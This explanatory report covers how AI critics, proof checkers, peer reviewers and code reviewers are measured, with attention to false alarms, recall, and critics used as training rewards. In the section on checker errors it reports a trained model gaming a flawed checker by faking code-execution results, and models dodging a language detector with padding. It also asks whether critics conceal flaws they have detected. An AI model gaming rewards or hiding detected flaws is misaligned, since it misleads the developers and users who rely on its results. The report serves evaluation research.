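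Repeated reviews can raise both recall and the false alarm rate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a language model that reads short Python programs and can block them. In a single reading, it blocked 10.7% of the flawed programs and about 4.5% of the correct ones, the latter calculated from Dong's other figures. When an objection in any of eight readings was enough to block a program, recall rose to 30.0% and the false alarm rate to 16.0%. Pooling twenty readings from three models raised them to 48.2% and 36.0%. Recall more than quadrupled, but it would overstate the improvement if reported without the false alarm rate.

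### ProcessBench's scoring rule

Zheng and colleagues designed ProcessBench's score to penalise both kinds of failure. The critic reads a solution in numbered steps and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Let *a* be its accuracy on flawed solutions and *c* its accuracy on clean ones. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

A critic with 80% accuracy on flawed solutions and 40% on clean ones scores the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or 53%, whereas the ordinary average would be 60%. A critic that always objects scores 0 however many errors it finds, because its accuracy on clean solutions is 0. A critic that never objects also scores 0, because it misses every flaw.

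Zheng and colleagues call this the F1 score, but unlike the usual F1, it doesn't change with the base rate of flaws. Accuracy on flawed solutions is also stricter than recall, because an objection to the wrong step counts as a failure.

Two critics can get the same score by making opposite mistakes. The table gives results on Omni-MATH, the hardest of ProcessBench's four collections.

| Critic | Accuracy on flawed solutions | Accuracy on clean solutions | Score |
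|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.6% | 90.9% | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.9% | 98.3% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 0.8% | 1.6 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same score, but GPT-4o failed to accept 34% of the clean solutions and Qwen2.5-72B only 9%. The last two models both score close to zero, but one accepted nearly every solution and needs to catch more flaws, while the other accepted almost none and needs to report fewer false ones.

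The difficulty of the problems matters as much as the choice of score. GPT-4o failed to accept 9% of the clean solutions to school problems and 42% of those to OlympiadBench problems. For o1-mini, the figures were 2% and 4%. A developer who tests a critic only on clean solutions to easy problems could easily miss a false alarm rate of 40% on hard ones.

The open models' results come from a majority vote over eight replies. With a single reply, QwQ's accuracy on Omni-MATH was lower on both flawed solutions (29.5%) and clean ones (41.9%). A developer should therefore test a critic using the same number of replies, and the same rule for combining them, as its users will.

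### Newer models on advanced proofs

All of those models date from 2024. Kong and colleagues report the same two accuracies for models from 2025 and 2026, on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They calculate the score in the same way, first from the verdict alone and then with a stricter test of the reasons. For the stricter test, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with the experts' notes on where the proof fails and why. Its grades agreed with the experts' in 96.7% of cases.

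| Critic | Clean proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons | Score with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 43.0% | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 50.8% | 57.7 |
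| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |

False alarm rates range from 4% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 33% for GPT-5.2. Most of these models are more likely to accept a flawed proof than to reject a clean one, so false alarms are not every modern critic's main weakness. GPT-5.2 did worse than GLM-5.2 on both flawed and clean proofs, so these results give no reason to prefer it over GLM-5.2.

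The choice between GPT-5.5 and Gemini depends on what share of the proofs are flawed. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, GPT-5.5 would raise about 190 false alarms and miss 27 flaws, while Gemini would raise 54 false alarms and miss 51 flaws. GPT-5.5 would make about twice as many mistakes in total, even though it has the higher score.

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections failed the test of reasons, and a score based only on verdicts would hide this.

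These rates come from unusually difficult cases. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which one model's repeated checks disagreed and removed those that were easy to judge, so the same critics would probably do better on ordinary proofs.

A model that proves theorems well doesn't necessarily recognise clean proofs. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more of the flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer of the clean ones (−0.49, which is weak evidence with only eleven models). GPT-5.5, the best at writing proofs, accepted only 53% of the clean proofs, while Gemini accepted 99%.

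### What clean examples changed

Kong and colleagues also trained their own critic and tested it after each change on 94 proofs kept out of training. Their results are direct evidence of how clean examples affect a critic.

| Version of the critic | Clean proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for correct verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
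| Trained with a reward that also covers the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert-labelled proofs, most of them flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With about 1,200 clean proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight readings that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Over the first four rows, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from 52% to 80%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 24% to 43%. A developer who watched only the first measure would have seen steady progress.

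Adding the clean proofs lowered it to 19%. The team made them by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections, then keeping the repairs that strong models accepted. Acceptance of clean proofs rose by 24.6 percentage points, while rejection of flawed ones fell by only 2.8, so the critic became less inclined to object and also better at telling the two apart. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the clean ones and rejected 80.0% of the flawed ones.

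The critic in the last row accepts 81.4% of clean proofs, and it accepts a clean proof on all eight readings 79.4% of the time. If its mistakes were independent from one reading to the next, that second figure would be only 19%. The critic must therefore object to much the same clean proofs at every reading, so a developer can collect those proofs and train on them.

If half of the 94 proofs are clean, a single proof can change the critic's accuracy on clean or flawed proofs by about two points. The critic had not seen the test proofs before, but it may have trained on other proofs of the same theorems, so it could do worse on unfamiliar problems.

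### False objections to scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve systems that review scientific papers. They planted a total of 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions. Eleven of the systems also reviewed all 30 papers without the planted errors, and the twelfth reviewed only the 15 in astrophysics.

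The table shows the share of planted errors that the main systems found, and the share of their objections to the unaltered papers that were false. The short prompt is one sentence asking for a referee's report, and the long prompt has 978 lines of instructions.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics: errors found | Astrophysics: false objections | Machine learning: errors found | Machine learning: false objections |
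|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5–22.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | under 9% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | under 9% | 51.1% | 11.5–22.7% |
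| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

Skepthical is the researchers' system, which combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations. Two small open models trained on past reviews had the highest rates of false objections and found less than 3% of the errors. A low rate of false objections is little evidence by itself that a critic works well, since Gemini with the short prompt had a low rate but missed almost nine in ten errors.

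These rates are shares of objections, not of papers. Skepthical's 2.8% means that 3 of its 106 objections to the astrophysics papers were false. Those three could concern one paper or as many as three, so the share of papers that drew a false objection could be from 7% to 20%.

The share of objections that are false can also rise when a critic makes fewer false objections. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false objections out of 131 (9%) with the short prompt and 9 out of 69 (13%) with the long one. The share rose because the long prompt roughly halved the number of general remarks, which are rarely wrong. A critic could likewise lower its share of false objections by padding its reviews with true but trivial comments.

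Unaltered papers can contain errors, and so can programs before a bug is planted in them. The researchers therefore used programs and panels of models to judge each objection, and counted an objection as false only when it was clearly wrong.

Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all false objections in both fields. A developer should break the results down by type of objection, because an overall false-objection rate of 5% can include one type that is wrong most of the time.

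The comparison may favour Skepthical because the researchers used its mathematics module to check every system's mathematical objections. Errors that the module makes consistently would go unnoticed in Skepthical's own reviews. A person checked the automatic rulings on only one paper, and only for the planted errors.

### One auditor under different severity rules

The results for Dong's auditor depend heavily on what counts as an objection. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote two solutions to each of 540 short programming tasks. Dong called a program flawed if it passed the tests the auditor could see but failed hidden ones, and correct if it passed both. Dong then tested the auditor on all 110 flawed programs and a random 150 of the correct ones. Its recall was 30.0%, which applies only to subtler bugs because programs with obvious ones had already failed the visible tests. The 95% intervals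 are wide, at 20% to 41% for recall and 10% to 22% for false alarms.

The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, grades each of its findings as blocking or advisory, and the main result counts only blocking findings as objections. Dong then recalculated both rates by applying four different counting rules to the recorded findings, without new reviews. The table compares the original rule with one that counts any finding as an objection, for eight readings by each auditor.

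| Auditor | Blocking findings only: recall | False alarm rate | Any finding: recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

GPT-5.6 Terra's recall is about eight times Claude's under the first rule but much lower than Claude's under the second. The ranking changes because Claude reported many more problems but graded few of them as blocking.

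To compare the two fairly, a developer needs their recall at the same false alarm rate. None of the four rules gives Claude a rate near 16%, but a mixture of two of them can. If a developer counted any finding on a random 41% of programs and only blocking findings on the rest, Claude would have a false alarm rate of 16% and a recall of about 27%. The difference from GPT-5.6 Terra's 30% is well within the uncertainty.

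A better critic has higher recall at the same false alarm rate. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra had 33% recall and GPT-5.6 Terra had about 21%, and both had false alarm rates of about 11%. This is better evidence of an improvement than any difference in the table, although Dong treats the comparison as exploratory.

The sweep came after the main results, so it can't confirm a hypothesis Dong had fixed in advance. The two auditors also ran with different randomness settings. Claude's readings were nearly identical each time, so taking eight of them could help it less.

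A critic may be right to object to a program but miss its actual fault. In one reading whose text Dong kept, the auditor reported a finding on 9 of the 110 flawed programs but described the real failure in only 5 to 7 of those 9.

### When the clean cases are flawed

A measured false alarm rate is reliable only if the clean cases are actually clean. In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor reviewed 74 small packages, each with code, results and a written report, all built to be correct. It objected to 12 of them, an apparent false alarm rate of 16%. Dong's team read the objections and found that 8 were right. Some of the reports, for example, incorrectly stated that the program had read its inputs from a file. The auditor had wrongly objected to only 4 packages, or 5%.

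The task description can cause the same problem. Dong gave the auditor scientific programs that each solved one step of a larger problem, but described the whole problem as the task. The auditor objected to 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases correctly noting that the program didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the description to cover only the single step, the rate on the same programs fell to 36.0%. Recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

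Someone should therefore read every objection to a supposedly clean case before counting it as a false alarm, although reading it won't always settle whether it is one. When Dong reran the auditor on the 150 correct Python programs, it objected to 20. A model picked out the specific inputs mentioned in each objection, and a script compared the program's results on those inputs with a reference solution's. Two programs gave a different result from the reference, nine gave the same result, and the other nine objections mentioned no input that could be tried. An AI agent designed and ran these studies under Dong's direction and made many of the judgements itself, and no person rated any of the material, so the counts need independent confirmation.

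For a few kinds of task, software can guarantee that a case is clean. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) generated 14,714 planning puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and used a planning program to label nearly a million possible moves. The labels show whether a move is impossible, leads to a dead end, forces a return to an earlier position, wastes effort or belongs to a best solution. They made these labels mainly to train models that score reasoning, but a solution made up only of best moves would also be a clean test case that no expert has to check. They also kept one type of puzzle out of training, which shows whether a model can handle a kind of task it has never practised. A developer can hold back a category of clean outputs for the same purpose.

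### How many clean cases a test needs

Fifteen clean cases are too few to show that a critic rarely raises false alarms. If its true false alarm rate is *f*, the chance that it raises none on *n* independent clean outputs is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 15 outputs, this is about 18%. For 100, it is about 3%. A quick approximation for larger tests is 3 / *n*.

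| Clean outputs tested | Highest plausible rate after no false alarms | after one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If a developer needs a false alarm rate below 1% because flaws are rare in the outputs to be reviewed, they need to test the critic on about 300 clean cases, even if it gets every one right.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that training has cut the critic's false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, a developer needs roughly 430 clean outputs to test the critic before training and a different 430 to test it afterward. Testing both versions on the same outputs usually reduces the number needed, because the developer can then look only at the outputs on which they disagree.

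These figures hold only if the outputs are independent. Several solutions to one problem are not independent, because a critic that misunderstands the problem may reject all of them. Dong's 110 flawed programs came from only 56 tasks, and allowing for this widened the interval for recall from 17 percentage points to about 21. Objections to the same paper are not independent either, so a hundred objections to 15 papers provide evidence about only 15 papers.

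### From symptoms to repairs

A critic that can abstain has three possible responses to each output: accept, object or abstain. Suppose it reviews 100 clean outputs, accepts 60, objects to 10 and abstains on 30. Its false alarm rate is 10%, the same as that of a critic that accepts 90, objects to 10 and never abstains. Reporting the share of each response, separately for clean and flawed outputs and for easy and hard ones, reveals each of the failures described below.

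| Symptom | What the test shows | Likely causes | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | Recall and false alarm rate are both near 100%. | The training data contain few clean outputs, the reward pays only for objections, or the prompt implies that something is wrong. | Add clean outputs with full step-by-step checks, balance the data and reward correct clean verdicts. If the critic never tries a clean verdict, fine-tune it on some before more reinforcement learning. |
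| Approves everything | Recall and false alarm rate are both near zero. | Many "clean" training examples have flaws, flawed examples are too rare, or false alarms cost too much compared with misses. | Recheck the clean labels, add flawed examples and raise the penalty for a miss. |
| Gives the right verdict for invented reasons | Recall is high, but many objections to flawed outputs don't name the real flaw. | The reward checks only the verdict, or the model that wrote the training critiques knew the verdict and made up reasons for it. | Reward the critic for real flaws, using a meta-verifier or marked positions, and have people read a sample of its correct objections. |
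| Abstains on everything hard | Few of its verdicts are wrong, but it gives almost none on hard outputs. | Wrong verdicts cost so much early in training that the critic stops giving them, or abstaining costs nothing. | Deduct a little for abstaining, or train the critic always to state a probability and apply the threshold for abstaining afterwards. |
| Is accurate only on easy clean cases | The false alarm rate rises steeply with difficulty. | The developer dropped clean outputs on which checkers disagreed, or hard tasks in the training data were mostly flawed. | Add hard clean outputs, especially those that the critic rejected and experts approved, and pair them with flawed answers to the same tasks. |

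## Deciding how readily the critic should object in use

The same critic can be strict or lenient, and the better setting depends on who reads its report and what happens next. A programmer who gets too many false alarms stops reading the reviews. A training program keeps using the reports despite false alarms, but it rewards any bad work that the critic lets through.

### A person who filters the objections

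McAleese and colleagues compared critiques written by people, by models, and by the two together, all on code in which a rater had already found a naturally occurring error. Contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it contained a nitpick or an invented bug. People working alone nitpicked and invented bugs much less often than CriticGPT, which did so substantially less often than prompted ChatGPT.

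Contractors working with CriticGPT raised false alarms at a rate between those of people alone and the model alone. They started from its critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. Most often they kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and they seldom added one. Their critiques covered about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT's own, and more than people found alone. The contractors therefore mainly filtered out false alarms, so a critic can object more readily when a similar reviewer checks its comments before they take effect.

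### Moving the operating point after training

Reinforcement learning alone had made CriticGPT cautious. Its critiques were more precise than ChatGPT's, but on natural errors they could be less complete. The team used a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search to get longer critiques without retraining the critic:

1. A program starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
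2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending of each and opens another quotation, so that the critic has to comment on another passage. It again writes four versions of each.
4. The program repeats this until it has completed four rounds. The first round gives 4 critiques and each of the others gives 8, or 28 in all.
5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest total of reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

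The length modifier sets the operating point. The table shows which of three invented critiques would win at three settings.

| Critique | Reward model score | Total with modifier 0 | with 0.2 | with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comment | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Three comments | 1.7 | 1.7 | **2.3** | 3.2 |
| Five comments | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | **3.4** |

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two to five quoted passages. The longer critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. A search can only choose among critiques the model can write. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more complete, but they never reached high precision.

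Every candidate in the search opens with a quoted passage and a comment on it, so the search can't choose a verdict that the output has no flaws. A developer could add that verdict as a 29th candidate and have the reward model score it. If it scored 2.1 in the example, the search would choose it with a modifier of 0 but not at the other two settings. This works only if the reward model was trained on ratings of such verdicts.

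The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for people who rate answers for training. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of ratings at each setting and training a model on each set, which was too expensive. In a more direct test, contractors got two solutions to a hard programming problem, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one. An early critic, used without the search, didn't help them significantly, probably because it couldn't find the bugs.

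### A code reviewer that favours precision

OpenAI later trained a code reviewer for everyday use as part of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted modestly lower recall in exchange for comments that programmers would trust, because people bypass a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

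value = *P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The reader has to check each comment, whether or not it is right. If a real bug report is worth 10, checking a comment subtracts 1 and a false alarm subtracts another 3, a comment with probability *p* of being right is worth 10*p* − 1 − 3(1 − *p*) on average. That is positive when *p* is above 4/13, or about 31%. The threshold from the section on rewards, which leaves out checking, would be 3/13, or about 23%.

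| Finding | Cost saved | Probability needed for a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Serious security hole | 100 | 4% |
| Ordinary bug | 10 | 31% |
| Minor bug | 3 | 67% |
| Remark on style | 0.5 | never worth making |

The last row shows that a nitpick can be harmful even when it is true, because reading it takes more effort than it saves. The threshold also depends heavily on how long a comment takes to check. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls dismissing a comment at first and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. If checking took 5 units of effort instead of 1, an ordinary bug would need a 62% probability of being real to be worth reporting.

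These drawbacks differ between projects, so OpenAI lets users adjust the reviewer through written instructions. The instructions it tested ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems, which gave higher precision, to sharing as many findings as possible, which gave higher recall.

Better evidence can help a critic find more real problems and raise fewer false alarms. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved the results further. A developer should therefore give the critic the context it needs before settling for a stricter threshold for objecting.

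Trębacz and colleagues report these results from deployment:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those pull requests that led to a code change | 46% |
| Comments on human-written pull requests that led to a code change | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | over 80% |

These are the developer's own figures, and none of them measures false alarms or recall. An author may ignore a correct comment, or change the code to satisfy a nitpick. The other 64% of Codex's pull requests received no comment, but the post doesn't give the share of them that had bugs. A reviewer that missed most bugs could produce the same figures, as long as authors acted on its comments.

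The gap between 46% and 53% may mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people treat code differently when they didn't write it. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on Codex's code and human-written code. But in a separate test on known bugs, its recall was consistently higher on human-written code. Recall also fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less time to think. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes.

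### When the critic supplies a training reward

OpenAI reverses its priorities for the automatic checks it uses to train code-writing models. Trębacz and colleagues want these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and accept that they may be over-sensitive. Such a check can use extra information about the task, so it relies less on guesses about what the developer intended. False alarms don't annoy anyone during training, but missing a mistake rewards faulty code and makes the model more likely to produce it again.

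But a false alarm also penalizes correct work. Suppose a check gives 1 point to each attempt it accepts and 0 to each one it rejects. With a false alarm rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, a correct attempt gets 1 − *f* points on average and a wrong one gets *m*. The model learns from the difference, which is 1 − *f* − *m*. If the errors are random, a percentage point of false alarms reduces this difference as much as a percentage point of misses. A stricter prompt that cut misses from 30% to 10% but raised false alarms from 5% to 40% would shrink the difference from 0.65 to 0.50.

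Experiments suggest that misses still do somewhat more damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which two checks for code had the same difference of 0.3. The model trained without errors scored 20.8, the one trained with mostly false alarms 16.0, and the one trained with mostly misses 14.6. Training with mostly false alarms therefore still lowered the score by 4.8 points.

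The contrast is greater when the errors follow a pattern the model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic, building one error at a time into an otherwise perfect checker.

| Error built into the checker | Effect on the model's real accuracy |
|---|---|
| False alarm on correct answers in a common mathematical format | learns later, ends about as high |
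| False alarm on every correct answer in English | learns much later |
| Miss on answers close to the right one | stops improving early |
| Miss on any answer containing "Certainly" | stops improving early |
| Miss on any answer containing "python" | falls to nearly zero |

If the critic raises a predictable false alarm, a model can avoid it by changing its format and then get an accurate reward. But a model can exploit a flaw that the critic predictably misses to get the full reward without solving the problem. In the "python" error, the model wrote text that looked like code and made up the result of running it.

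These results support OpenAI's preference, but the second row also shows a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. One model avoided the false alarms by answering in Chinese, and the other by padding its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Trębacz and colleagues warn of a similar effect in code, where a model that learns to pass an over-sensitive check may become overly cautious. They therefore train the reviewer meant for people as a separate task.

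Egashira and colleagues also point out an exception, which is that the model can't learn anything in a subject where the checker rejects every answer, because no change of format helps. Real checkers can come close to this on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

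Such false alarms do more harm under GRPO because they leave more groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the checker rejects half of the correct ones but never accepts a wrong one.

| Attempts that are correct | Groups with mixed rewards, no errors | with half of correct attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% | 34% | 18% |

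The false alarms hardly matter on the easier problem, but on the hard one they remove almost half of the groups the model could learn from.

### Evidence from real checkers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss for a widely used program that compares mathematical answers with a reference. Of 226,000 answers the program rejected, two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. Early in training, the program found no correct attempt for 50% of problems, although only 35% had none.

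The researchers then had a small language model recheck every rejection, which raised accuracy on some tests by up to 10%. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. The program checks only final answers and fails mostly on differences in language and format, so a critic that reads whole solutions may raise quite different false alarms.

Rechecking alone helped less in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where it improved the average result over the simple program for only one of four models. One possible reason is that the second checker accepts some wrong answers, which replaces false alarms with misses. Using a language model as the only judge was worse still, lowering the average for a 7-billion-parameter model from 41.1% to 29.6%.

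Using the rechecks to estimate the false alarm rate *f*, then adjusting the training for it, beat the simple program for all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. An accepted attempt gets a weight of *f* and a rejected one *f* − 1. If *f* is 20%, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct attempt is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong attempt that is accepted 10% of the time averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore pushes the model away from wrong attempts without penalizing correct ones on average.

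Cai and colleagues also tested a checker that missed 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. Training without the adjustment lowered a model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with it raised the score to 31.9%. Because the checker made both kinds of error, the drop can't be attributed to false alarms alone.

Lenient judges can fail too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs, using a language model as a judge to predict whether each program would pass its tests. Both judges accepted over 90% of the programs that passed, so they raised few false alarms, but more of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. The model trained with the smaller judge reached a score of 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. The model reached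 0.871 when trained with the larger judge and 0.900 when trained with real tests. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and caution that the comparison can't show which kind of error matters more.

An over-sensitive critic is therefore a reasonable choice when a model could learn to exploit missed flaws, but it can hinder learning on hard tasks. A developer should measure how often the critic misses flaws and how often it objects wrongly, using the model's own attempts and separating easy tasks from hard ones. Rechecking rejections is most useful on tasks where the critic rejected every attempt, because a single wrong rejection there can hide the only example from which the model could learn.

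### Readers who take a clean verdict as a guarantee

A reviewer that seldom objects, and is usually right when it does, also gives many clean verdicts, which its users may trust too much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes are flawed, and a reviewer objects to 40% of the flawed changes and 2% of the sound ones. About 69% of its objections are right, which would earn it a good reputation. But 60 of its 942 clean verdicts are wrong, so a clean verdict lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 6.4%.

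Suppose also that people find half of the flaws in whatever they read, and that authors fix every flaw that anyone reports.

| Who checks the changes | Flawed changes that get through |
|---|---|
| People check everything, without the critic | 50 |
| The critic checks everything, then people do too | 30 |
| People check only what the critic objects to | 60 |

In the last row, a useful critic makes the outcome worse because people have stopped looking for flaws themselves. This happens whenever the critic has lower recall than the people it replaces. The 30 in the middle row is probably optimistic, since the flaws a critic misses may also be harder for people to find.

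OpenAI has seen signs of this reliance. In the talk, Trębacz reports that people are starting to treat the review as verification and may assume that approved code is safe to deploy. The company tracks how many problems still get past the reviewer, and Trębacz doesn't consider the issue prominent yet. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix. That would suggest the reviewer catches more problems than people miss by reading less carefully, but the post gives no numbers or comparison group. These are a developer's observations of its own product, and they don't measure how much less carefully people read after a clean verdict.

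A developer can limit the risk by having the critic report its standard and what it checked, for example "no serious bugs found; the database code was not available". People should also fully review a random sample of the changes that received clean verdicts. Otherwise, the team sees only the critic's objections and can't estimate its miss rate.

### Flaws the critic finds but leaves out

A critic can also report no flaw after detecting a possible one. Under OpenAI's rule, a reviewer should not report an ordinary bug if it estimates a 25% chance that the bug is real. That may be right for a busy programmer, but someone preparing a security audit would want to know about the possible bug.

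There is good evidence that critics leave out flaws they could report. Trębacz reports that GPT-5 has lower recall when told to report only serious bugs the developer would surely fix than when told to report everything. CriticGPT's critiques became more complete when the search forced it to continue. In Dong's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported many more problems than it graded as blocking. In all three cases, some of the extra findings were false alarms, so the difference overstates how many real flaws the critic had left out.

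It is less clear whether rewarding silence can teach a critic to conceal a flaw it has recognised. McAleese and colleagues used their classifiers for planted bugs to look for bugs that critics detected but didn't report. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Because critics often reported bugs the classifier had missed, the classifier was a poor guide to which bugs a critic had detected, and the researchers left the question open.

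The safer design separates finding flaws from deciding which to show. The critic lists every suspected flaw with a probability, and training rewards it for the accuracy of those probabilities, for example with the Brier score. A program then shows each reader the flaws whose probability exceeds that reader's threshold and saves the rest. A programmer would see only the likely bugs, an auditor could open the full list, and the developer could check whether any of the hidden findings were real.
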